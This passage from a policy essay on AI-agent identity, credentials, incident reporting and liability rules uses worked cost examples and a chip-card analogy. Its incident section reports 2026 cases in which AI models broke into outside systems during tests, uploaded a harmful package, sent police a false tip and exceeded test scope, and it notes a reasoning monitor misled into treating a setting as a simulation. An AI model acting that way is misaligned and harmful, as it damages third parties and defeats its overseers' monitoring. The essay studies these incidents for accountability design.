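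The figures for MCP somewhat overstate the agreement, because a company can support a protocol without using it. Staufer and colleagues noticed that companies often promote their own connectors over open MCP ones. A2A's six supporters are also too few to show that it has won. Still, MCP's lead of 20 to 1 over request signing needs an explanation.

The most likely explanation is that a communication protocol benefits its adopters sooner. If the procurement service adds MCP, its agent can use any tool that already supports it, and the tool's owner may gain a customer. Both companies can benefit even if no others adopt the protocol. An agent ID mostly helps the shop when something goes wrong, and it can get the agent blocked. That risk gives deployers a reason to hide the ID, but they have no comparable reason to hide that their agents can use MCP.

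Differences between communication protocols are also easier to overcome. A small program can translate messages between formats, and Chan and colleagues point out that many agents can fall back on ordinary language. A program can also convert a credential, but the stationer still has to decide whether to trust the company that signed it. IBM could merge its protocol into A2A by agreeing on software, whereas two issuers that want to recognise each other's credentials also have to agree on how strictly to check an agent and who pays when a check is wrong.

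MCP may still help with part of the identity problem. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) note in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* that MCP uses OAuth as its main method of authorising access. Companies that adopt MCP to connect their tools therefore have a reason to adopt OAuth too. Of the stationer's four questions, the one about the user's permission is probably the closest to having a common answer, at least where the user has an account.

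It is too early to say whether MCP will become hard to change. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* says the July 2026 version "marks a break" with the earlier standard. Maintainers can make such a break while a protocol is young and most of its users update their software often. A similar break in BGP would disconnect networks that could no longer read their neighbours' messages, so its maintainers can't make one.

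### What NIST has produced

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to encourage common standards for agents. Its main document on identity so far is the concept paper by Booth and colleagues, which proposes a project to test how existing standards apply to agents. The candidate standards include MCP, OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE, a system that gives running software a cryptographic identity inside a company. The project is intended to produce a practice guide with worked examples built from commercial products.

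The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announced a conference talk for 10 November. The demonstration project was still "planned" at that point. In the meantime, NIST had published the August blog post and a second one in October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). After nine months, the initiative had given companies advice about identity but no tested design.

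The first project also leaves out the stationer's problem. Booth and colleagues limit the project to agents within a company that controls both the agents and the systems they use. They exclude external agents from untrusted sources and say that later rounds could cover agents that deal with the public. Starting within companies is sensible because existing tools work best there, but companies also need the least help from each other in that setting.

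NIST can still define terms, show which standards work together and expose gaps before companies spend money on them. The law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks are not binding but often influence what supervisors expect and what public bodies buy. The US government, a large potential customer, also has no unified system across agencies for identifying agents, according to Doug Cossa, an intelligence official, as reported in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). If agencies bought only agents with a particular kind of ID, deployers would have a reason to support that ID before any shop did.

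A practice guide can't make a large network recognise a rival's IDs, though, or make a shop pay for checks that mainly benefit others. It also has no force in China. In October 2025, the OpenID Foundation warned that the field needed to agree on common standards before proprietary products divided it. More than a year later, there are more proposals, and NIST has not chosen among them.

### Issuers that win business by checking less

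Even if all credentials used the same format, issuers could differ in how carefully they check what they sign. An agent's operator usually chooses and pays the issuer. Suppose one issuer tests each agent for a week and charges 5,000 euros, while another sends a questionnaire and charges 500. If shops treat the two credentials alike, even a careful operator has little reason to pay for the test. The strict issuer must then lower its standards, lose business or persuade shops to distinguish between the two.

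Operators with poor records may need a credential most, because they have to reassure shops and can't rely on their name as a well-known company can. The credential may therefore attract the worst applicants, a problem economists call adverse selection.

Benjamin Edelman tested for this in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009) by comparing websites that displayed a privacy seal sold by TRUSTe with websites that didn't. His sample was about half a million sites visited by customers of a US internet provider. He measured trustworthiness separately with SiteAdvisor, a service that downloaded programs from sites to look for spyware and gave sites new email addresses to see whether spam arrived. SiteAdvisor's tests marked 5.4% of the sites with the seal as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

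The difference remained when Edelman looked only at complex commercial sites, so the fact that simple personal pages rarely buy seals doesn't fully explain it. Sites with a privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau, which was harder to get, did slightly better than average. This suggests that seals can be useful when the check is strict. The study is limited because SiteAdvisor tested for spyware and spam, while TRUSTe certified privacy policies. A site that accurately described its bad practices could still have qualified. But visitors would probably have taken the seal to mean that the site was safe.

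In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had also skipped the yearly reviews it had promised in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay 200,000 dollars to settle. This was less than 200 dollars for each missed review, which may well be less than a proper review would have cost.

A hypothetical example shows how strict an issuer of agent credentials would have to be. Of 1,000 agents, 100 are careless and 900 are careful. Because careless operators need reassurance more, 60% of the careless agents (60) apply for a credential, but only 20% of the careful ones (180) do. For simplicity, the issuer never rejects a careful agent.

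| Careless applicants the issuer rejects | Careless share with a credential | Careless share without one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% |
| 40 of 60 | 10% | 10% |
| 54 of 60 | 3% | 12% |

If the issuer approves everyone, a shop that prefers certified agents gets five times as many careless ones. The issuer has to reject two-thirds of careless applicants just to keep the credential from being misleading, and at that rejection rate the shop still learns nothing from it.

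Credentials can also be uninformative because they measure what is easy to measure. Fane's trust score gives 25% of the weight to successful signature checks and 15% each to uptime, completed actions and the absence of security alerts. User ratings count for 2%. The agent that ordered 40 boxes could have signed every request correctly, stayed online and completed all three orders. With full marks for everything except user ratings, it would score 0.98. Under the draft, that score falls in the highest of five levels, which makes an agent eligible for sensitive operations such as financial access.

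Wide adoption could make such weak credentials more dangerous. The stationer will keep its other checks while few agents have a credential, but once nearly all do, it may drop the confirmation step for large orders and ship the 40 boxes at once. Adoption would look successful if measured by the number of certified agents, even as mistaken orders became more common. Lock-in would then make it hard to replace the credential with a better one.

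### Making issuers check properly

Chan and colleagues suggest oversight of issuers and openness about how issuers work. They also argue that a credential should contain only claims that somebody can feasibly verify. Unlike "This agent is trustworthy", "This agent asks a human to confirm orders above 500 euros" is a claim that an issuer can test and a shop can use. Narrow claims also make it easier to show that an issuer was wrong, so they help with each of the remedies below.

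An audit could take a sample of an issuer's credentials and repeat the checks. Its value depends on who hires the auditor, since an issuer that pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied the same conflict in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so it isn't clear which mattered most.

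A similar fund for agents needn't be expensive. If 10,000 agents each paid 20 euros, the fund could afford 500 repeat checks at 400 euros each. If an issuer had skipped one check in ten, a random sample of 500 of its credentials would include about 50 skipped checks, which would be hard to explain as accidents. But somebody has to run the fund and make issuers contribute.

Publishing records takes less work. Fane proposes a public log that lets a registry add entries but not quietly remove them. Anyone could then see which credentials an issuer had signed, and the issuer couldn't backdate one after an incident. Website certificates already use such logs. But a log doesn't show whether the issuer checked the claim it signed. Issuers would also have to publish their tests, the share of applicants they reject and the complaints about agents they certified. With those figures, the stationer's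 trade association could have spotted an issuer like TRUSTe without repeating any checks.

Some checks may not require shops to trust an issuer. TRACE is an open standard for hardware-backed evidence about running agents (Poireault, *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*, 2026). Such evidence could help show that an agent is running the same software that an issuer tested, but not that the software reads "40 pens" correctly. For these checks, shops would have to trust the hardware's manufacturer instead of an issuer.

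Liability would make an issuer pay when it signs a false claim. Suppose a check costs 200 euros and a quarter of applicants would fail it, as in the table's first row. If each false credential causes 2,000 euros of harm, an issuer that skips the check expects to pay 500 euros per applicant, so checking is cheaper. If only one victim in five can trace the harm to the credential and win compensation, the expected payment falls to 100 euros per applicant and skipping the check is cheaper again. Issuer liability therefore works poorly until shops can identify agents and report incidents. It could also drive out small issuers, which can't afford a large claim, and leave the market to a few big ones.

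Networks and marketplaces could act faster than courts by refusing credentials from a bad issuer. Browser makers did this to DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer of website certificates, after attackers broke into its systems in 2011 and created false certificates for Google and other sites. DigiNotar went bankrupt within weeks. The threat of removal is effective against a small issuer, but removing a large one would also cut off thousands of careful operators that had paid for its credentials. Networks and marketplaces should therefore agree on the grounds for removal, and on how operators can move to another issuer, before any issuer becomes too large to remove.

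## Why remediation is adopted later than attribution

Shared systems for remediation are less developed than those for attribution. A good credential can help a stationer find out who was behind an agent's order for 40 boxes of pens, but the stationer still has to get the pens back, and somebody has to stop the agent. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, July 2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, found the strongest convergence around attribution, increasingly through identity credentials for agents. It described infrastructure for detecting and remedying harm as less mature. Tools that monitor running agents are mostly built into individual systems.

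Incentives explain more of the delay in adopting remediation than technology does. A site that can recognise agents can block or charge them from the first day, so it has a reason to pay for attribution even if no agent ever makes a mistake. Remediation between companies is useful only after a mistake, and much of the benefit goes to someone other than the company that paid for it. Technology probably explains only part of the delay, since shops gave refunds and took complaints long before AI agents existed.

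### Why companies report too few incidents

Suppose the procurement service discovers that its agent misreads quantities as numbers of boxes. Twenty other services use the same model and may have the same fault. A public report would save each of them 5,000 euros, or 100,000 in total, but would cost the procurement service 40,000 (10,000 in staff time and 30,000 in lost business). The procurement service can fix its own agent without telling anyone, so unless the law requires a report, it saves money by staying silent. The other services face the same choice whenever one of them finds a fault first.

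In July 2026, a report by OpenAI helped its competitor Anthropic find security incidents of its own. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by starting a review of 141,006 of its own test runs on 23 July. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had gained access to outside organisations' systems. OpenAI itself faced demands from AI executives for more detail, according to Fortune (2026).

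Anthropic's disclosure also drew scrutiny. A follow-up letter published by the office of US Representative Casar asked whether anyone had seen unusual activity before 23 July and who was responsible for reviewing the network logs.

Both companies reported anyway, so voluntary reporting happens. OpenAI had less to gain from silence because Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion. Anthropic's case is better evidence of voluntary reporting, since the two organisations it had reached by the time it published had not noticed anything. But both companies are large, closely watched developers, and a small procurement service would gain less from a reputation for candour.

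Public counts of incidents can also penalise the companies that search most thoroughly. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. After finding it, the company widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by an initial scan. A company that searched none of its records would have had nothing to report and might have looked safer.

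Bengio and colleagues argue that shared incident reporting is in the interest of both companies and countries, and compare it to competing aircraft manufacturers pooling accident data. The comparison shows that rivals can share safety information, but deployers can often hide an agent's mistake, which manufacturers can't do with a plane crash.

### Confidential reports and named reports

In the United States, pilots can report safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA, not the aviation regulator, runs the system and removes names before sharing the reports. Pilots have a personal reason to report, because those who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

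Confidentiality alone would not give a service a reason to report faults. In the example, it would save the procurement service the 30,000 euros of lost business, but the service would still spend 10,000 euros on the report and gain nothing. An industry body could provide a reason by showing the reports only to members that contribute. If each of the 21 services found one fault a year, each would spend 10,000 euros on its own report and save 100,000 euros by reading the other 20.

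A member could still hide its own fault and keep the full 100,000, because the body can't tell a service that had no incidents from one that hid them. Complaints filed under agent IDs would help. If shops had filed 50 complaints about a service that reported no incidents, the body could ask the service why.

Confidentiality also has drawbacks. The stationer, as the injured party, can't use an anonymous report to claim a refund, and an office choosing between procurement services can't tell which has the worst record. Reports that name the responsible company can be used for both purposes, but companies are likely to file fewer of them and word them more carefully. Chan and colleagues think that holding companies accountable for incidents will probably require some government intervention.

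Sometimes the injured party wants confidentiality as well. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) leaves out the names of the affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. For the same reasons, it gives less detail about each case than it otherwise would, which leaves other developers less to learn from.

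A reporting scheme could treat near misses and harm differently. If the office manager catches the order for 40 boxes while it is still in the procurement service's queue, no outside party has a claim, and a confidential report would let others learn from the mistake with little effort. Once the boxes have shipped, the shops need to know whom to contact. Similarly, in aviation, the protection for pilots who report incidents doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

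### What reversals cost a shop

With rollbacks, the party that has to undo an action can no longer count on it being final. Suppose a stationer receives 1,000 orders a month from agents and earns 10 euros on each order that stands. A reversed order earns nothing and costs 15 euros in return postage and restocking.

If customers reverse 2% of the orders, the shop earns 980 × 10 − 20 × 15 = 9,500 euros a month. If they reverse 8%, it earns 920 × 10 − 80 × 15 = 8,000 euros, so it loses 1,500 euros, or about 16% of its profit from agents. It could recover the money by charging about 1.63 euros more for every order that stands, but careful customers would be paying for other people's mistakes.

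Chan and colleagues point out that merchants may find it hard to predict demand if the reversal rate varies a lot. The rate might vary a lot with agents, because many customers may be using the same software, and one fault could cause hundreds of orders to be reversed at once. For example, the rate might be 2% in nine months out of ten and 62% in the other, after a faulty update.

| Month | Orders reversed | Shop's profit in euros |
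|---|---|---|
| Every month at 2% | 20 | 9,500 |
| Every month at 8% | 80 | 8,000 |
| One bad month at 62% | 620 | −5,500 |

With one bad month in ten, the reversal rate still averages 8% and profit still averages 8,000 euros. But in the bad month the shop loses 5,500 euros and has to take back stock from 620 orders. A shop with little cash might refuse reversals for agents because of that one month, even though agents are profitable on average.

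The cost of a reversal also depends on timing. If a customer cancels before the shop has packed the order, a reversal might cost 1 euro instead of 15. If the reversal rate stayed at 8%, the shop would then earn 9,120 euros, nearly as much as at 2%. The stationer may therefore be willing to offer a one-hour cancellation window but not a 30-day one, though the shorter window helps only if someone notices the mistake within the hour.

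### Moral hazard

The reversals themselves could cause the rise from 2% to 8%. Suppose the office manager can check each order before her agent places it. Checking costs 1 euro of her time and cuts the share of mistaken orders from 8% to 2%. A mistake she can't reverse costs her 40 euros, so checking saves 6% × 40 = 2.40 euros per order, which is more than the 1 euro it costs. If she can reverse any order for free, checking saves her nothing and she may stop.

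People take less care when somebody else pays for their mistakes, which economists call moral hazard. Across 1,000 orders, customers save checking time worth 1,000 euros, but the stationer loses 1,500 euros. Chan and colleagues warn that developers, too, would have less reason to build good oversight into their agents.

They suggest borrowing terms from insurance, such as premiums, deductibles and co-payments, and ask whether access to rollbacks could depend on an agent's reliability. In the example, each reversal costs the shop 25 euros, with 10 euros in lost profit and 15 euros in handling. The table shows how different charges would affect the office manager's decision.

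| Rule | What the customer pays | What checking saves her per order | Is checking worth 1 euro? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free reversals | Nothing | 0 | No |
| Flat premium | 2 euros per order | 0 | No |
| Deductible | 20 euros per reversal | 1.20 euros | Yes |
| Premium based on past reversals | 0.50 euros per order at 2%, 2 euros at 8% | 1.50 euros | Yes |

The flat premium covers the shop's costs at an 8% reversal rate, but the office manager pays it whether or not she checks. A deductible of more than about 16.70 euros restores her reason to check, because she pays it only when she reverses an order. A co-payment of 80% of the shop's cost, or 20 euros, would have the same effect.

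Deductibles reduce the number of small faults the procurement service hears about. The service learns of faults from reversal requests, and if a reversal costs 20 euros, customers will put up with mistakes that cost them less. Charging the office manager also doesn't fix software that misreads "40 pens". The charge should fall on whoever could have prevented the mistake, but the shop usually can't tell whether that was the customer or the deployer.

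Deciding access by an agent's record produces errors of its own. Suppose the shop withdraws free reversals from any agent with more than three reversals in its first 100 orders. About 14% of agents with a true reversal rate of 2% would lose access through bad luck, and about 4% of those with a true rate of 8% would keep it. A longer record would reduce both errors, but a new agent has no record. A careless operator could also escape a bad record by returning under a new name, unless the shop could link the new agent to the same operator. An insurer that covered many shops could pool their records, but it too would need to link agents to their operators.

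### Why attribution and remediation need each other

A reversal request must be linked to an order, an agent and a responsible party. Without those links, a competitor could cancel the office's orders, or a thief could ask for the refund. Reports also need a recipient, especially when agents run on their users' own computers. Chan and colleagues note that no intermediary can monitor such agents, so reports from counterparties may be the only information about them.

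A party that controls the affected system can sometimes remediate harm without attribution. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a Claude model uploaded a harmful package to PyPI, a public library of software. PyPI's security systems removed it automatically, which didn't require identifying whose agent had uploaded it. But the package had been available for about an hour, and 15 outside systems had already run it. PyPI could not undo the effects on those systems or stop the model from trying something else.

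Attribution is also worth less to a site if deployers don't respond to complaints. In the earlier model, a site that spends 3,000 euros a year on verification gains 10,000 if every agent signs. Suppose 7,000 of that gain comes from complaints that deployers answer and 3,000 from blocking bad agents. If deployers ignore complaints, the site gains only 3,000 even when every agent signs, which just covers its spending on verification, so it has no reason to start.

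A deployer can improve this by itself. The procurement service could promise to pay for the return of any mistaken order that a shop reports under one of its IDs. If its agents make mistakes in 2% of orders and each return costs 15 euros, the promise costs 0.30 euros per order. A careless rival with an 8% error rate would pay 1.20 euros per order. Because the promise costs careful deployers less, it also gives shops some evidence of who is careful.

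A deployer's promise of remediation is useless to a shop that can't read the agent's ID, and few shops will read IDs until many deployers make such promises. Chan and colleagues found in early 2025 that some civil society groups collected reports of AI incidents, but no mechanism committed industry or government to respond to them.

### Who noticed the incidents of 2026

In only one of the cases in the table below, victims noticed harm and then failed to find its source. This suggests that missing attribution is not the main obstacle to remediation.

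| Incident | Who noticed it | How the source became known | Time until the affected party could learn whose agent it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion at Hugging Face, 9 to 13 July | Hugging Face and OpenAI, separately | OpenAI's investigation and contact between the two security teams | 12 days at most |
| Three intrusions by Claude models, the earliest in April | Anthropic, on 24 July | Anthropic's test records | Three to four months for the earliest |
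| A fourth intrusion by a Claude model, in January | Anthropic, in August | Anthropic's test records | At least six months |
| False tip to Philadelphia police, 18 July | Anthropic, on 28 September | Anthropic's test records | 81 days |

Hugging Face was the exception. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. It reported the case to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI identified its own models as responsible. The activity had ended eight days before OpenAI's announcement, according to the timeline in Fortune (2026), so Hugging Face had been able to protect its own systems without knowing whose agent it was.

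Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page had a police form for tips about an unsolved murder, and the model submitted a made-up sighting. Its instructions prohibited destructive submissions but did not rule out forms, according to Anthropic's account as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

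Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) dates Anthropic's discovery of the tip to 28 September. The company notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police found the tip in their website's records only after this notice, marked as spam and never forwarded, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. They called the delay "unacceptable". Because the spam filter had caught the tip, detectives wasted no time on it, but the police also didn't notice that an agent was sending false reports.

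In another case, an outside tester, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found the problem and reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had exceeded the scope of a test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October. AISI was running the agent itself, so it did not have to search for the source. As a government body that doesn't sell the model, it also had no customers to lose by reporting.

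### Would a shared channel have helped?

A shared channel would probably have helped Hugging Face most. Hugging Face could have used it to send the times and technical traces of the intrusion to every large developer at once, and each could have searched its own records. OpenAI had also noticed odd activity, so it might have found a match quickly. This could have saved up to five days after Hugging Face's announcement, or fewer if OpenAI contacted Hugging Face before going public. An agent ID would have been less reliable, since an agent that has escaped its test environment may not carry one.

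In the police case, 72 of the 81 days passed before Anthropic found the tip. A better way to contact the police could have shortened only the remaining nine-day period. A complaints channel would have received no reports of the three intrusions Anthropic found in July if the victims had not noticed them. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the test logs in real time would have helped.

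Better monitoring also has limits. Anthropic later tested its new monitors on these incidents and found that the live ones reliably caught such behaviour. But a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the setting as a simulation.

A channel between developers and their suppliers might have prevented some of the harm. The same outside partner built the tests in all four of Anthropic's incidents. If someone had noticed the January intrusion and told the partner, the partner might have found the open internet connections before April.

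Existing public records did not play this role. The AI Incident Database dates one of the intrusions to 30 July, the day Anthropic published its account, although the company had found the intrusion by 24 July. The entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is dated 1 September. Such records can help researchers study incidents, but measuring response times from the database's date would miss the whole delay.

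These cases may understate the value of attribution. Most are public because a developer found them in its own test records. The table leaves out any case where a victim noticed harm but never traced it to an agent. Mistakes in ordinary commerce are also easier to see. An office that receives 40 boxes of pens by mistake will notice, and the shops will then need to know whom to call.

Developers also need a way to reach the people their agents affect. When Anthropic published its account on 30 July, it had been trying for three days to contact one of the three organisations. Many websites already publish a security contact in a file called security.txt, which works without any agreement between the two sides. With agent IDs, a site could also send an automatic receipt to the agent's operator whenever an agent submits a sensitive form. Anthropic could then have received a message from the police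 website on 18 July, although a person or program would still have had to read it.

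## How liability rules change the incentive to be traceable

An agent's operator can use a receipt to learn about a mistake, but the victim can also use it to find out whom to sue. A deployer that makes its agents traceable may therefore pay for the technology and also pay damages it would otherwise have escaped. Some liability rules add to this disincentive, while others can make it cheaper to be traceable than to stay hidden.

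### Liability as a price on harm

Liability makes whoever causes harm pay for it, so it works like a price on harm. Suppose the procurement service's agents cause €100,000 of harm a year, and an extra check on quantities would cost €30,000 a year and cut the harm to €40,000. If the service had to pay for all the harm, it would add the check because it would save €60,000 in damages, but if it paid for none, it would have no reason to.

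Under strict liability, the service pays for the harm its agents cause even if it was careful, so it would still owe 40 with the check in place. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. A court would probably expect a company to spend 30 to prevent 60 of harm, so a service with the check would owe nothing and the victims would bear the remaining 40. Either rule gives the service a reason to add the check, as long as victims can find the service.

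Careful deployers have less to fear from attribution under a negligence rule than under strict liability. In a negligence case they can use their logs to show that they took care, whereas under strict liability the same logs mostly help the person suing.

### How attribution raises a deployer's bill

Suppose victims can trace 20% of the harm caused by a service's agents back to the service if the agents carry no IDs, and 90% if they do. Under strict liability, with harm of 100, adopting IDs raises the service's expected liability from 20 to 90. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that anyone who makes or uses AI agents risks liability, and so would prefer, other things being equal, that nobody could trace the agents' actions.

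The 20% figure is invented, but tracing is probably unreliable today. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* found few documented deployments where people could reliably trace an agent's actions to a human, limit those actions to what that human had delegated, and contest them afterwards.

A low chance of tracing also weakens the reason to be careful. At a 20% chance, the check on quantities saves the service only 12 in damages, less than its cost of 30. At 90% it saves 54, so a service with IDs would add the check and pay 30 for it plus 36 in damages, or 66 in total. Victims would then bear 4 of uncompensated harm instead of 80. They gain 76 and the service loses 46, so adoption produces a net gain of 30, but the service is still better off staying hard to trace and paying 20 in damages.

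A court could reverse this incentive by multiplying damages when a victim traces an agent that carried no ID. If it multiplies them by five, the expected bill without IDs is 20% of 500, or 100, compared with 90 with IDs. Adoption is then worthwhile if the IDs themselves cost less than 10. If the service adds the check either way, the expected bills are 70 without IDs and 66 with them, so adoption saves only 4 before the cost of the IDs.

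In this example, the multiplier has to exceed 90/20, or 4.5. It would have to exceed 18 if victims could trace only 5% of harm without IDs, but only about 1.1 if they could trace 80%. Investigators can usually trace a single serious case, as Chocron and colleagues pointed out, so a small multiplier might be enough for serious harm. Minor mistakes, such as the order for 40 boxes, would need a very large multiplier, and a court may hesitate to award 18 times the price of the returned pens.

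### Other rules that can reverse the incentive

If a deployer kept no records, the law could presume that its agent caused the harm and hold the deployer liable unless it proves otherwise. Suppose that without IDs, victims find the deployer in 40% of cases but can prove that its agent caused the harm in only half of those, which gives the 20% above. The presumption would raise the deployer's expected bill without IDs from 20 to 40, still well below the 90 with IDs, because it doesn't help victims who don't know whom to sue.

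A safe harbour reduces adopters' liability. On its own, it would have to cut their damages by more than 78% to make adoption pay. With an 80% cut, adopters pay 18, but victims then receive less than the 20 they got when agents had no IDs. Combining a smaller cut with higher damages for non-adopters works better. If courts double damages for agents without IDs and cut them by 60% for agents with IDs, non-adopters pay 40 and adopters pay 36, so victims receive almost twice the original 20.

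The law can also make intermediaries pay for harm whose source they can't identify. Suppose victims can always find the platform that hosts the service's agents. Without IDs, the platform pays for the 80 of harm that nobody can trace. With IDs, only 10 is untraceable, so the platform would save 70 by requiring them. It can enforce the requirement by refusing to host deployers that don't comply. But a cautious platform might also turn away small deployers it knows little about.

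| Rule | Bill without IDs | Bill with IDs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary damages | 20 | 90 |
| Fivefold damages for agents without IDs | 100 | 90 |
| Presumption against deployers without records | 40 | 90 |
| 80% reduction for adopters | 20 | 18 |
| Double damages without IDs, 60% reduction with them | 40 | 36 |
| Platform pays if it can't name the deployer (platform's bill) | 80 | 10 |

### The chip-card liability shift

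Another approach is to move losses to whichever side lacks the safer system. US card networks did this in October 2015 to get banks and shops to adopt chip cards.

Older payment cards store their data on a magnetic stripe, which criminals can copy onto a counterfeit card. A chip produces a new code for each payment, so a copy is of little use. But the chip protects a payment only if the bank has issued a chip card and the shop has a terminal that can read it. Similarly, signing helps to trace an AI agent only if the deployer signs and the site verifies the signature.

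Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018), in *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States*, explain that the card networks announced in 2011 and 2012, without a US government requirement to use chip cards, that they would change who pays for counterfeit fraud in shops. (EMV is the chip card standard.) The bank that issued the card had generally paid, but from 1 October 2015 the shop would pay if the bank had issued a chip card and the shop couldn't read the chip.

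The table illustrates this rule with invented costs. Counterfeit fraud costs 10 a year, falling to 2 if the bank issues chip cards and the shop installs chip terminals. The cards cost the bank 2, and the terminals cost the shop 3.

| Bank issues chip cards | Shop reads chips | Who pays for the fraud | Bank's total cost | Shop's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Bank | 10 | 0 |
| Yes | No | Shop | 2 | 10 |
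| No | Yes | Bank | 10 | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | Bank | 4 | 3 |

The new rule changed only the second row. Under the old rule, the bank would have paid 12 in that row and the shop nothing, so the shop had no reason to buy a terminal. Under the new rule, the bank gains by issuing chip cards whatever the shop does, whereas before it lost money by moving first. Once the bank has issued the cards, the shop saves 7 by buying a terminal, so nobody has to wait for a critical mass.

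Adopting chip cards was expensive and took years. One estimate in Fortune (2015) put the total cost at $8.65 billion. A survey reported in Security Magazine's *EMV Merchant Adoption Slower Than Expected* (2016) found that only 37% of US merchant locations were ready four months after the deadline. Visa (2019) counted 392,000 locations that accepted chip cards in September 2015 and 3.7 million, or 80% of storefronts, in June 2019. By 2022, chips handled nearly 90% of in-person credit card payments, up from less than 5% in 2015, according to the Kansas City Fed.

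The liability shift moved fraud losses to shops. Hayashi and colleagues compared a year before the shift with the year after it, using data from companies that process card payments for shops. Shops' losses from in-person fraud rose from about 1 cent to 7 cents per $100 of sales. They lost about 9 cents per $100 on magnetic-stripe payments and 0.02 cents on chip payments. Fraud on stripe payments had not risen overall, so most of the increase came from the new rule.

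Shops with more to lose also seem to have adopted chips faster. Department stores lost 25 cents per $100 on stripe payments, and chips handled 32% of their in-person sales. The figures were 13 cents and 46% for grocery stores, and 3 cents and 13% for restaurants. But this comparison covers only a few kinds of shop, and size may explain part of the difference. Terminals needed certification before they could process chip payments, and Hayashi and colleagues think large merchants may have had priority.

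Some smaller shops bought terminals in time but still had to pay for fraud while they waited for certification. Visa eventually stopped charging shops for counterfeit fraud under $25 and limited how many fraudulent charges per card account they had to cover. A liability rule for agents could likewise penalise a deployer that is ready to sign but still waiting for an issuer's credential.

### Where the fraud went

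Fraud losses can rise for businesses outside a new system, as they did for petrol stations. American Banker's *EMV's proving its mettle in counterfeit reduction* reports that their deadline was originally October 2017, but the card networks postponed it because replacing the equipment would take more time and money than they had expected. In the year after the 2015 shift, only 1% of in-person card sales at petrol stations used chips. The stations' fraud losses rose from about 1.3 to 5.3 cents per $100, even though the liability rule had not changed for them. Hayashi and colleagues infer that criminals were probably using magnetic stripes more while they still could.

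Fraud also grew online, where a chip doesn't help. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) estimated that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Total card fraud therefore rose by about $400 million, but spending rose too, so fraud per $100 spent hardly changed.

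Chip cards may not have caused all of the increase in online fraud. Fortune reported that fraud on payments made without the physical card rose by 40% to 100% in the three years after Australia, Canada and the UK adopted chips. But American Banker's *Common knowledge was wrong* reports that merchants and card networks disagree about whether chips caused the US increase.

The long-run effect on counterfeiting is also unclear. Visa reported that by early 2019 the value of counterfeit fraud had fallen by 87% at shops that had completed the upgrade and by 62% at all shops. The Kansas City Fed later looked at debit cards on networks such as Visa, Mastercard and Discover, and found that counterfeit fraud fell from 9.0 cents per $100 in 2015 to 6.6 in 2017, but was back at 9.1 in 2021. Both findings can be correct, since they cover different cards and years.

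One possible reason for the rebound is that criminals copy stripe data onto a card with a deliberately damaged chip, so the terminal falls back to the stripe. Agents could similarly avoid attribution by sending unsigned requests, for as long as sites accept them. The liability shift got shops to adopt chips, but its effect on total fraud is much less certain.

### A loss shift for agents

Payment companies could write a similar rule for purchases by agents. Suppose the stationer's checkout can verify a signed record of what the office manager permitted. The procurement service would pay for returning the 40 boxes if it sent no such record, and the stationer would pay if it ignored a record it was sent. Card networks could apply this rule without waiting for agent IDs, because they have contracts with banks and shops on both sides of the payment and can trace even a temporary card number to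 the account behind it.

The rule would also need to cover orders that go wrong even though both sides did what they should. The chip in a payment card only has to show that the card is genuine. A signed record might show that the office manager allowed her agent to buy pens, but the agent could still misread the quantity. It would make sense to charge the deployer for that mistake, since the deployer can fix the agent.

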